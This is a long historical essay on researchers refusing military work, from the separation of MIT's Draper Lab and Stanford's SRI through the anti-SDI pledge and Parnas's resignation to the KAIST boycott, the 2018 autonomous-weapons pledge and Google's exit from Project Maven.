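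MIT's ties to the laboratory lasted too. In 1970–71, 349 students had what MIT called significant educational contact with it. At the end of the decade, more than 300 MIT students a year still worked, studied or did research there, and people affiliated with MIT made up a third of the board, according to Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*. MIT's catalogue described the laboratory's work to students as "guidance control of aerospace and marine vehicles", while the laboratory's annual report listed the same work as Trident I and cruise missiles. Every Monday a local group handed out leaflets outside, and one member asked whether Draper couldn't provide jobs doing other things. This was still a demand for conversion, but the group no longer had a university administration it could pressure.

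MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory because its research was, in Hill's words, "not so close to the hardware". Yet Lincoln had developed a radar that could detect Viet Cong soldiers through jungle foliage. Someone protesting the Vietnam War had more reason to object to that radar than to Poseidon, a nuclear missile that was not intended for use in Vietnam.

Lincoln made a small start on civilian work. Its air traffic control staff grew from 10 to 28 in 1970–71, and it doubled a program on outpatient health care, but MIT admitted that such projects remained a small fraction of the total. MIT still runs the laboratory for the Pentagon. It employed 2,200 people in 1997, according to MIT News. *MIT Lincoln Laboratory* on Kris Yotam's wiki now gives a staff of 4,500 and a budget of $1 billion for fiscal 2024.

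### The Stanford Research Institute

Stanford founded SRI in 1946 to do research for West Coast industry. The university's trustees elected SRI's directors and could dissolve the institute. Commercial clients did not bring in enough money, so SRI turned to the military. By 1965, according to Leslie, Pentagon contracts supplied about 64% of its revenue. In 1968 SRI had 1,500 professional staff, compared with the university's 1,000 faculty members.

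In October 1968, two days after a radical student group demanded that Stanford get out of Southeast Asia, the acting president announced a committee on SRI. It had five professors, five students and two members whom the president chose, according to the Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Stanford-SRI Study Committee Records*. When it reported in April 1969 it was badly divided:

- Seven members signed the majority statement, which proposed selling SRI to itself under restrictive covenants. These were terms of sale that would forbid work on chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" subjects.
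- Some members thought such covenants too hazy to enforce. They wanted Stanford to get the best price it could and spend the money where it would do the most good.
- A radical minority wanted conversion, with Stanford taking control of SRI and redirecting its research.

Two students in the minority, Bauer and Cleaver, complained that the committee had spent six months on the legal and financial details of each option, in a cost-benefit style that assumed away any conflict between the students and the businessmen who served as trustees. They had gone along with this until about a week before the end, when they realized that their dissent no longer fit the report they meant to attach it to.

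The April Third Movement, the student coalition that occupied Stanford's electronics laboratory that month, also favored conversion. In guidelines reproduced in Altenberg's *A3M (April Third Movement), Stanford University*, it argued that peace required both an end to war research and centers of peaceful research, and that Stanford and SRI could together form such a center. The student newspaper called for Stanford to keep SRI. So did one SRI employee, who admitted to the institute's president that its research offended the students' morals and asked for new research guidelines, according to A3M Reunion's *Historical Archive*.

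Most of that employee's colleagues disagreed. A poll of SRI staff found little sympathy for any restrictions on contracts and considerable support for leaving Stanford. Staff thought the majority's sale plan was unaffordable and the proposed oversight committee was insulting. This was a serious problem for conversion because a research institute consists mostly of its researchers. If Stanford had imposed a new program on people who didn't want it, many could have left and taken their contracts elsewhere.

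On May 13 the trustees voted to separate SRI without restrictions, although the faculty senate had asked for further study and a decision by the fall, as A3M Reunion records. The trustees said that special restraints, or reform by fiat, would cripple a first-rate institute. They also said that merging it with the university would go against the staff's wishes and commit Stanford to applied contract research on a scale foreign to an educational institution. They hoped an independent SRI would do more for society but did not make this a condition. Students blocked an SRI building in protest, and police drove them off with clubs and tear gas and arrested sixteen.

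The trustees published the terms in January 1970. SRI would buy its independence by paying Stanford 1% of its gross operating revenue each year, up to a total of $25 million. Its revenue in 1969 was $58 million, about half of it from military contracts. At that level, SRI would pay about $580,000 a year and need 43 years to finish. Stanford would no longer be responsible for the military work but would earn a little from it for decades, and the annual payments would grow if SRI won more contracts.

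### Columbia, Princeton and Michigan

The Institute for Defense Analyses was a Pentagon research contractor sponsored by a group of universities. Columbia was a member, and its president, Grayson Kirk, sat on the institute's board. When students occupied Columbia buildings in April 1968, one of their demands was that the university leave the institute. That year the institute ended university membership and put individuals in charge instead, but it continued to work for the Pentagon.

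At Princeton, the institute had a campus building for a division that did mathematical work on codes for the National Security Agency. Students blockaded the building in 1967 and 1970. In the mid-1970s the division moved elsewhere in Princeton and kept working for the agency.

The University of Michigan gave up the Willow Run Laboratories within about a year of exempting them from its 1972 limits. They became the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan, an independent nonprofit, and kept developing sensors for the military and for civilian mapping. Most of Michigan's classified work therefore continued outside the university.

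### The Lucas plan

None of these universities gave conversion much of a trial, and most of the people who asked for it came from outside the laboratories. The best test came from Lucas Aerospace, a British company whose own workers proposed conversion. The company made aircraft components, about half of them for military use, and was cutting jobs. Its shop stewards, the workers' elected union representatives, had formed a committee across the company's sites and unions. In 1974 they met Tony Benn, the industry minister, who encouraged them to draw up their own plan.

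The stewards first wrote to about 180 outside experts for ideas and got only a handful of replies. They then asked their own members what they could make with the skills and machines they had. The resulting plan, published in January 1976, proposed some 150 products, including heat pumps, wind turbines, kidney machines, a hybrid engine for vehicles, a bus that could run on roads and rails, and a cart for children with spina bifida.

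Management rejected the plan within months. It said the company should stay in the aerospace business it knew, and it refused to negotiate with the stewards' committee, which was outside the official bargaining arrangements. The Labour government did not force the company to change its position, and national union officials were lukewarm about a committee that bypassed them. Engineers and students at sympathetic colleges built prototypes of a few products, including the road-rail bus, but Lucas never adopted the plan. In 1981 it fired Mike Cooley, a design engineer and one of the plan's leading advocates.

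The Lucas workers had met the two objections that did the most damage to conversion at MIT and SRI, since they had proposed other products and were themselves the company's staff. They failed anyway because management controlled investment and they had no way to change its decisions. Nobody tried converting the factories, so the plan's failure doesn't show that they would have lost money. Heat pumps, wind turbines and hybrid cars all became large industries, but that took decades and, in many countries, a lot of public subsidy. A company that had started on them in 1976 might well have gone bankrupt before the markets grew.

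### Does separation count as a success?

Separation achieved something for people who mainly wanted to change the university. MIT's governing board decided that MIT should not develop weapons for deployment, and it accepted a financial risk by giving up a laboratory that spent around $50 million a year. Draper has remained independent for more than half a century. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* also argues that for a time military work was either outside the universities or more obviously connected to them, which made it easier to scrutinize. After separation, Draper openly called strategic systems its principal endeavor in its annual report.

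Chomsky argued almost the reverse, that a laboratory is easier to watch and influence while it belongs to a university. He seems to have been closer to right, judging by the evidence from Draper. MIT students kept working there, relying on a catalogue entry that didn't mention missiles, and professors no longer had a committee that could hold up a proposal.

Keeping the laboratory would not necessarily have stopped Trident. If MIT had refused the work, the Navy could have given it to a company, and Draper's engineers could have followed, as 25 Stanford engineers had gone to SRI. But the Navy would have lost time and perhaps part of a team that had designed the guidance for its earlier submarine missiles. It lost almost nothing through separation. For anyone who wanted fewer weapons, separation was a defeat, and arguably worse than keeping the laboratory at MIT with Sheehan's committee reading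 its proposals.

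## Personal pledges to refuse military work

People who cannot change their employer's policy can still refuse to do the work. A personal pledge is a public promise to refuse, usually made before anyone has offered the signer the job or the money. A petition needs the employer's agreement to succeed, but a pledge binds only the signer, so a physicist can keep one whatever the university decides. However, the military can usually ask somebody else, so signers have to hope that nobody else is as good or that their refusal will persuade others.

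### Norbert Wiener's letter

Soon after the Second World War, a scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company wrote to the mathematician Norbert Wiener to ask for a copy of a paper. Wiener had written it for a government research committee during the war. He refused, and The Atlantic Monthly published his reply.

Wiener (1947) wrote in *A Scientist Rebels* that scientists customarily gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it, but that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that doing so was not necessarily innocent. He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would do nothing to protect American civilians.

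Wiener admitted that his refusal would not hold up the project. The paper belonged to the government, and the man who wanted it could get it there with enough effort, so Wiener was protesting only "pro forma". He was glad of the chance to raise the issue, and he sent the letter to other scientists so that they could decide what they would do in his place. He also said that he did not expect to publish any future work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists", which was a more substantial promise because nobody could obtain a paper he had never written.

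In *Pure Science*, a column in the Trotskyist paper Labor Action, Fenwick (1947) called Wiener's refusal honorable but of limited use. He added that Wiener's critics had lower moral standards than Wiener but reasoned more consistently.

### The pledge against missile defense

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) soon became known as Star Wars. In 1984 it set up an office under the physicist James Ionson to bring in universities and small businesses. The next year the office told prospective researchers that the response had been "immediate and overwhelming".

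Physics Today reported in July 1985 that David Wright, a postdoc at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, had begun campaigning in May against taking the money. John Kogut and Michael Weissman, physicists at the University of Illinois, joined them, and the two groups circulated the same text to science and engineering departments around the country.

*The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Thomsen 2018), a teaching case on research ethics, reprints the pledge in full. The signers believed that no defense could be reliable enough to protect the American population, and that a weaker one would lead both sides to build more missiles and more defenses, undermine arms control and make nuclear war more likely. They warned that university groups doing open research would probably have to work in consortia with groups doing secret research, and noted that SDI officials conceded they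 might classify any open project that succeeded. They also argued that researchers who took the money would lend their institution's name to the program just when it needed support in Congress. They pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", encouraged others to join them, and hoped to persuade the public and Congress to drop the program.

The pledge was partly a petition to Congress, though it made no demands of the universities. APS's *Interface with the Public*, a discussion guide from the American Physical Society, points out that scientists who only wanted to refuse the money could have done so silently. The Cornell physicist David Mermin gave the reason for refusing openly. He thought Congress would take every application for funds as a sign that scientists endorsed what he called Reagan's "dangerous fantasy", whatever disclaimers came with it.

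By May 13, 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. They included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. Science for the People's *Science and the Military*, a 1988 magazine issue sympathetic to the pledge, put the eventual total at more than 7,000 Americans, including 19 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry, and about 5,000 scientists abroad, more than 3,000 of them in Japan.

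Despite these numbers, most physicists may have wanted some SDI research to continue. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the program, commissioned a telephone poll of 549 members of the American Physical Society. Respondents considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, but favored basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. Those who signed the pledge were refusing to do research that most physicists in this poll supported. Someone could support the research but refuse to do it if they accepted Mermin's argument that taking the money implied endorsing the program.

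### What happened to the program

Ionson said that the pledge would have no impact because most signers worked in irrelevant disciplines. His office's spokesman gave a better reason. Early in 1986 scientists had sent the office 3,000 unsolicited research proposals, and it had money for only 10% of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. If that was right, half the applicants could have withdrawn and the office would still have had five proposals for every one it could fund. Gronlund conceded that plenty of people were willing to do the work.

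In 1982 dollars, SDI funding for universities grew from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in 1986, while scientists were signing the pledge. It fell to $101.3 million in 1987, but there were so many applicants that a shortage of willing scientists is unlikely to explain the drop. Charles reported in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that even at Cornell, an electrical engineer, J. R. Shealy, used SDI money for research on growing semiconductor crystals.

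Funding totals can't show whether the refusals left the program with weaker researchers. Ionson had wanted the country's most brilliant minds, and after many of them refused, he said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". Few physicists would agree, but the program did little basic research, so it may not have needed the top physics departments much.

The pledge probably had more effect in Congress. General James Abrahamson, who ran SDI, said in the fall of 1985 that only a few diehards opposed it. A year later he admitted that the signature campaign was "having a lot of impact". Congress tried to cut $2 billion from a request of $5.7 billion for 1988. An aide who worked on the issue could not say how much the pledge had contributed, and by then there were other good reasons to doubt the program. A report by two senators, based on interviews with more than 60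 SDI researchers, had found that a near-term defense would destroy at most 16% of incoming Soviet warheads. The pledge added to a general impression that scientists did not believe in the program, and that may have mattered more than the loss of the signers' labor. The program survived until 1993, when the Clinton administration renamed it and narrowed its aims.

### What refusing cost

For most professors, the pledge meant giving up one source of money among several. Pierre Hohenberg, a physicist at Bell Labs, explained that most scientists at government and industrial laboratories did not solicit funds, so promising not to would be meaningless. Promising not to work on SDI, he said, was "the same as saying you want to quit your job". He and others instead wrote a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. About 2,100 scientists and engineers from more than 130 laboratories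 signed it.

Professors faced some risk too. In 1985 Colonel Paul Theuer, who directed an Army laboratory at the University of Illinois, ordered his staff to end all collaboration with opponents of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), but he withdrew the order after heavy criticism. In 1986 Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research, said that professors could say what they liked, but that he was "also free not to give the money". The Pentagon said he was speaking hypothetically. But it controlled 73% of federal research and development spending, so a young physicist might reasonably have worried that refusing SDI money would put other grants at risk.

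Researchers also faced pressure to sign. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, shared the signers' worries about the program but urged extreme caution about pressuring colleagues. Refusing must have been awkward for a graduate student whose whole department had signed. But a pledge, unlike a ban, leaves people who don't sign free to take the money. At Tufts, a large majority of the faculty voted in October 1985 that SDI research should not take place on campus. The vote was nonbinding, and the administration disregarded it because the university did not prohibit faculty research of any kind. A Tufts professor could still have signed and kept the pledge without the administration's permission.

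### Parnas and the software

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, had no general objection to weapons work. He had helped develop software for Navy aircraft and still consulted for the Navy. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel that paid its members $1,000 a day to advise the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on the computing needed to run a battle. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight short essays he sent with his resignation.

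His argument began with the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In an analog device, which continuous mathematics describes well, a small change in input produces a small change in output, so an engineer can rule out surprises by keeping the parts within their normal range. A large program has an enormous number of distinct states with little repetition among them, and a tiny change in input can have a drastic effect. Nobody can test every state, and mathematical proofs of correctness could not yet handle even small systems.

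Programmers therefore make software reliable by using it, finding the errors and fixing them. Parnas mentioned that the military flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Nobody could test a missile defense under realistic conditions before a nuclear attack, and the attack would be over before anyone could fix a bug. The software would also depend on assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, which the Soviets could change on the day of the attack. Parnas concluded that nobody could ever trust the system, because even if the programmers happened to get it right, they would have no way to know.

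The SDI office replied that SDI was a research program and that simulation could test the software, according to The New York Times (1985). John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, denied in his draft *Statement on SDI* (1985) that computer science gave any basis for "inherent limitations" on reliability. He cited AT&T's telephone switching software, which had close to 50 million lines and worked. He was right that no theorem forbids a correct program of that size. But AT&T's software handled real calls every day, and engineers could learn from its failures, so the example does little to answer Parnas's point about testing.

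The panel that Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, gave the best reply. *Summer Study 1985* (1985), its final report, concluded that the software would be feasible within several years if SDI designed the whole system around it. If weapons and sensors depended less on tight central coordination, engineers could test small parts and infer how the full system would perform. The panel conceded that the usual approach, designing the weapons first and the software afterwards, might not produce reliable software at any price. It did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, but they only had to stop enough warheads to make Soviet planners unsure of success.

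That was a much lower standard than Reagan's. Parnas had asked whether anyone could trust the system enough to give up nuclear deterrence, while the panel mostly asked whether the system could strengthen deterrence, so they could both be right. In May 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found a significant probability that software problems would cause a catastrophic failure. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* cited this finding in order to dispute it.

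### When one refusal matters

Parnas knew that his resignation would not stop the program, and the panel finished its work without him. But he wrote in 1986 that "there will be no program" if everyone who knew the shield would fail refused to take part.

No scientist can bring about a general refusal alone. Someone who refuses gives up money or a job, while the program loses only the difference between that person and the next one willing to do the work. If the replacement is nearly as good, the program loses almost nothing. Economists call this a collective-action problem. All the opponents of a program might prefer that everyone refuse, yet each can reasonably think that their own refusal will achieve nothing.

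A refusal has more effect when replacements are scarce. In 1957, eighteen leading West German scientists publicly refused to work on nuclear weapons, and their country could not easily have replaced them. Science for the People exaggerated when it credited them with ending a government bomb project. West Germany had already renounced making nuclear weapons in 1954, and in 1958 its parliament still voted to equip the army for American ones.

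A refusal can also matter because it informs people, even if the program fills the vacancy the next day. Parnas's resignation mattered mainly for this reason. He had seen the program from inside, had worked on weapons before and was giving up good pay, so officials could not easily dismiss him as a pacifist or as someone from the wrong field, which was how Ionson dismissed the physicists. Newspapers in several countries covered his resignation. In an interview published as *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he said he had expected to lose all his military contracts over it and was surprised to keep them.

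In the same interview he agreed with Einstein that refusing to work on weapons may in some circumstances leave the world to its worst enemies. This risk is greater if a pledge succeeds, because a refusal can do little harm unless it deprives an army of a weapon. People who hope for that result need to be right that the army should not have the weapon.

### The KAIST boycott

In April 2018 more than 50 AI researchers outside South Korea pledged to boycott KAIST, a leading Korean technical university that had recently opened a center for defense and AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. The researchers, organized by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its research projects until its president gave an assurance that the center would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. The president, Sung-Chul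 Shin, gave that assurance almost at once, and Walsh called off the boycott within days.

The threat worked quickly partly because a university that wants to be prominent in AI needs contact with the field's best-known researchers, and KAIST could not replace them. The demand was also easy to meet. Shin said that KAIST had never intended to build such weapons. If that was true, the boycott did not change the center's plans, and the researchers had no right to inspect its work to check. The center stayed open, with Hanwha as its partner, and could still do other military research. The promise was also vague, because governments and experts have never agreed on what "meaningful human control" requires. The assurance was mainly useful as a public statement that KAIST's staff and foreign partners could cite if the center later broke it.

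### The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons

That July, the Future of Life Institute (2018), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, announced a much larger pledge at an AI conference in Stockholm. About 2,400 individuals and more than 160 companies and organizations had signed it. Google DeepMind signed as an organization, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean signed as individuals.

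The pledge's signers called on governments to create strong laws against lethal autonomous weapons. DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge to Not Develop* (2018) describes these as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. In the meantime, the signers pledged to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons (quoted in Fortune, 2018).

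This promise is much harder to apply than the one from 1985. A physicist could tell whether a grant came from the SDI office, but engineers working on a general AI model can't tell whether they "support" autonomous weapons without knowing who uses the model, what for, and how indirect a contribution can be and still count. The pledge left these questions open and gave signers no guidance on what to do if their employer took on such work, the problem that had led Hohenberg and his colleagues to write a letter instead.

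The problem arose in April 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who resigned over the agreement, argued that signers of the pledge could not stay at Google and say nothing. The Pentagon wanted autonomous weapons, and Google had given up the ability to stop it from using Gemini in them. In Turner's view, people who kept improving Gemini were therefore supporting the weapons, and not knowing exactly what the military did with it was no excuse. He thought signers could honestly explain in public how staying was consistent with the pledge, say plainly that they no longer held to it, or quit, and that those who did none of these would teach others that such promises mean little.

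A signer could reply that the pledge concerned a particular kind of weapon, which Gemini is not. An agreement that doesn't rule out a use is different from a project to build the weapon, and there is no public evidence that the military has put Gemini in a weapon that chooses its own targets. "Support" also needs a limit. If it covers everyone who improves a general product that an army might adapt, it covers people who make computer chips, operating systems and mapping software, and hardly anyone in the industry could have signed in good faith. A signer might add that employees can argue against a specific weapons contract only if they stay.

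This is a good reason to think a signer could stay at Google without breaking the pledge. But Turner asked for this kind of explanation, so it helps only signers who are willing to give it in public. Signers promised to hold themselves to "a high standard" until governments passed laws, so it is fair to ask them what that standard requires.

On August 5, 2026, several weeks after Turner published his argument, news broke that Dean was leaving Google. Turner welcomed the departure as honoring the pledge but acknowledged that no public information linked it to the Pentagon agreement. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) described a leadership reshuffle announced the same day, delayed models and a run of other departures, and gave no sign that the pledge was Dean's reason. Unless Dean explains why he left, outsiders can't tell whether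 he was keeping the pledge or just changing jobs, and other signers can learn little from his example.

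## Project Maven and the contract Google did not renew

Project Maven is the usual example of tech workers stopping military work, but the project continued after Google left. Early in 2018, Google employees learned that their company was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage. Thousands of them signed a protest letter, and on June 1, less than three months after the news became public, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. Google kept working on Maven until March 2019, and other contractors carried on afterwards. In 2026, the US military used Maven to find and strike targets in a war with Iran.

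### What Maven did with drone footage

Bob Work, then deputy defense secretary, started Project Maven in April 2017 because the military's drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. In *Written Statement for the Record*, his testimony to Congress as the Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026) recalled analysts who spent sixteen-hour days searching the feeds for tiny anomalies. Maven's engineers thought machine learning models could scan the video first and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared.

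In *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the Gizmodo article that first revealed Google's role, Conger and Cameron reported that the Pentagon wanted the models to identify objects in as many as 38 categories, including vehicles. The system also let the military track individuals as they came to and left different places. By December 2017 the military was reportedly using it against the Islamic State.

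Google said that the technology flagged images for a human to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". The director of Michigan's Willow Run Laboratories had made a similar argument in 1971, that sensors aren't ordnance. Maven's software didn't fire anything, but Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) pointed out in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that some drone operations relied on this kind of analysis to identify people to kill.

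### What the contract was worth

Google won the work in September 2017, after what Aileen Black of its defense sales team called a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights". It was a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company that held the contract with the Pentagon, and the terms prevented either side from issuing press releases without the other's consent. Black described all this in emails that reporters later obtained for The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018).

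She put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months. As the program grew, she added, spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took this to be Google's expected revenue, but it could also mean the Pentagon's budget for the whole program, of which Google would get only a share.

The sales team wanted Maven mostly for what it might lead to. Black linked it to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud. The Pentagon had just announced the main contract for that move, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It was also speeding up a security certification that Google needed to sell cloud services to the government, which Black called "priceless".

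Google said publicly that it was providing open-source tools from TensorFlow, its machine learning software, for use on unclassified data. An internal timeline shows that it did more. In October 2017 the general in charge of Maven, Jack Shanahan, visited a Google lab to meet 50 members of the team, and the following week some of the team went to Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would use the product. Google's engineers worked with the military on the user interface and were considering "more challenging use-cases". TensorFlow is free, so the Pentagon was presumably paying for the engineers.

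The people who made the deal expected it to be unpopular. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist at Google Cloud, warned her colleagues that it was "red meat to the media" and could spoil the company's message about humanistic AI. Black thought the news would get out eventually and suggested that Google announce the deal on its own terms, but the company did not.

### From the message boards to the press

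According to Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), most employees outside the cloud division heard nothing about Maven until February 2018, five months after Google signed the contract. Questions about it then began to spread on internal message boards. Some employees were outraged, while others thought the project raised ethical questions the company ought to discuss. Gizmodo published its article on March 6.

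Early that year, nine engineers in the cloud division had also refused to build a security feature called an air gap, which physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed something like it to win sensitive military contracts, and the engineers did not want to help the government wage war. Urs Hölzle, the company's top technical executive, listened to them and said he would postpone the feature, according to one person who spoke to Bloomberg News. Another said the engineers had only reduced its scope. Other employees admired them and called them the "Group of Nine", and current and former staff described their refusal as a catalyst for the larger protests.

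An air gap is not very difficult to build, so Google could easily have given the job to someone else. The nine had little bargaining power if we consider only how hard they were to replace. Hölzle may have been more worried about how his other engineers would react if he overruled the nine.

### The letter and the resignations

The signers opened their staff letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, by declaring that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked Google to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They also rejected the defense that Google only supplied a tool. "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties", they wrote, in a passage that the Software Ethics Casebook reproduces.

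*Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that the letter had more than 3,100 signatures by April 4, including those of dozens of senior engineers. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) put the number for April as a whole at about 4,000. In June Bloomberg News reported more than 4,000, roughly 5% of full-time staff. Jacobin (2018), a socialist magazine that supported the campaign, reported nearly 5,000.

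A Google spokesman objected that most of the early signers added their names before the company could explain the project, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. That may have been true in early April, but several hundred more people signed after the company began explaining it.

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, did most of the explaining. She defended the deal at a companywide meeting and at one point told staff it was worth "only" $9 million. At a town hall in the second week of April, she apologized that Google had signed the Maven contract without ethical principles. She said the company was drafting them and would take on no more work of this kind until it had them. *Google Is Reportedly Drafting ‘Ethical Principles’ After Employee Fury* (Meyer, 2018) relays this account from the trade publication Defense One, whose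 sources added that some employees left the meeting still worried about JEDI.

By May 14 about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven, according to *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018). Jacobin wrote of "dozens", but most other accounts give the lower number. Some left for ethical reasons and others because of how managers had handled the complaints. One said they had become "less and less impressed" with how the company treated people's concerns. Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who had joined in 2011 and left in April, complained of poor communication about the contract and said that in earlier years "it felt like you were really listened to". In Hirschman's terms, these employees had tried voice and turned to exit when voice seemed to be failing.

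### The outside researchers

In mid-May, academics published their own letter supporting the staff. More than 700 had signed by early June, and more than 1,000 by the summer. *An open letter to tell Google* (2018) gives the full text, which contains a more detailed case against Maven than the published parts of the staff letter.

The academics made three main arguments. First, they argued that more accurate image analysis would not legitimize drone strikes like those the United States had carried out on people because of patterns in their behavior, without knowing who they were or what they had done. Second, they predicted that commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to reduce or drop human review, which would bring the military close to using drones that killed on their own. Third, they feared that the military might combine its surveillance with the personal data Google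 held on people all over the world, though they offered no evidence that this had happened.

They asked Google to end its Maven contract, to promise not to develop military technology or let the military use the personal data Google held, and to support a ban on autonomous weapons.

### The announcement of June 1

At the end of May, The New York Times reported Greene's $9 million figure, and on May 31 The Intercept published the emails that contradicted it. The next morning, Greene announced at a regular Friday meeting of the cloud division that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. People who knew of the decision told The Intercept that the company had not promised to refuse other military contracts involving AI.

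On June 7 Pichai published AI Principles that ruled out weapons but allowed other military work. Google has since rewritten them. On June 8 Greene wrote to staff that she "did not always have accurate information" about Maven and that the $9 million figure was wrong. She said she had not corrected it sooner because a correction would have leaked and started another "press cycle".

The staff therefore won less than they asked for. They wanted Google to cancel the contract, but Google declined to renew it instead, so the work continued for another nine months. They also asked for a policy against all warfare technology that would bind Google's contractors as well, and Google published a principle against weapons.

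Google may have found it hard to cancel the contract. It had agreed with ECS Federal on an 18-month project, and it never said publicly whether it could leave early or what leaving would have cost. It could have met the second demand, for a broader policy, without anyone's permission, but it declined because it still wanted military customers. Greene had made government contracts central to her plans for the cloud business, and Google kept pursuing them after the announcement.

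### Why Google gave way

Google's share of the contract was worth about $10 million a year, when its parent company, Alphabet, had annual revenue of roughly $110 billion. Giving it up cost Google little immediate revenue, but the sales team had seen the contract as a way into much larger deals. Managers may have hoped they could still win those deals by dropping the one that staff were angry about.

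Bad publicity mattered too. Li had worried about it from the start, Greene admitted that she had let a false number stand to avoid more of it, and the announcement came a day after the leaked emails appeared. But the staff generated much of the publicity by talking to reporters throughout, so it is hard to treat it as a separate cause. Amazon is a rough comparison. According to Black's emails, it also had some Maven work, but it faced far less protest over it from its own employees and did not announce that it was leaving.

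Google also had reason to fear losing people it could not easily replace. Wakabayashi and Shane wrote that the company was "hoping to head off a rebellion", and that many of its top AI researchers saw Maven as a first step toward using their work in advanced weapons. In 2018 few people in the world could do leading AI research, and several rich companies were competing to hire them. A dozen resignations alone do not harm a company of about 80,000 people, but Google's managers could not know how many of the 4,000 signers would also resign.

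The evidence that Google's leaders were divided is weaker. Eric Schmidt, its former executive chairman, headed the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon on Maven, while Hölzle had been willing to accommodate engineers who did not want to do such work. In the leaked emails, Li worried about how the contract would look but did not object to doing it, though she is sometimes counted among the doubters. The company did tend to keep its distance from the military. When it bought the robot maker Boston Dynamics in 2013, it honored the firm's existing military contracts and said it would not pursue new ones. Google had therefore chosen not to continue military work before, without a staff revolt.

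Google's fear of losing researchers seems the best single explanation for its decision not to renew the contract, although this explanation relies heavily on anonymous sources. The contract was small, which made it easy to act on that fear. If the staff had kept quiet, Google would have had little reason to leave a program that was going well and growing. In April, a month after the news broke, the Pentagon gave Maven another $100 million.

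### JEDI

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, saying that it could not be sure the work would be consistent with its AI Principles and that parts of the contract required government certifications it didn't have. It added that it would have bid for some of the work if the Pentagon had not insisted on a single supplier.

The missing certifications might well have been decisive on their own. Amazon and Microsoft already had approval to hold some of the government's most sensitive data, while Google had only a lower level of approval. Amazon and Microsoft were the two finalists the following summer (Superville and O'Brien, 2019, *Lawmakers to Trump*). Google probably wouldn't have won the contract even if it hadn't withdrawn.

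Still, the staff may have contributed to the second reason as well as the first. The nine engineers had refused to build the air gap, one of the things Google needed to compete for this kind of work. Nobody outside the company knows how long they delayed it. But if the delay lasted into the fall, their refusal may have done as much as the principles to keep Google out of JEDI.

Microsoft employees also asked their company to drop out of the competition for JEDI. Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* quotes their reply to the argument that another company would take Microsoft's place. They would ask that company's workers to refuse too, because "a race to the bottom is not an ethical position". Parnas had expressed the same hope about missile defense, and it ran into the same difficulty. Microsoft stayed in and won the contract in 2019. After a long legal fight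 with Amazon, the Pentagon canceled JEDI in 2021 and then split its replacement among four companies, including Google.

### Who took over the work

In March 2019, as the Maven contract was ending, Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, emailed staff to confirm that the company would not renew it. He wrote that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, wrote that Google appeared to be hedging on its commitment to cut ties with Maven.

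Building a system to recognize people and vehicles in drone footage is meaningfully different from renting out the computers it runs on, and Google's engineers were no longer building it. But the letter had asked Google to stay out of warfare technology altogether, and anyone who signed it for that reason could fairly complain that the company was still making money from Maven.

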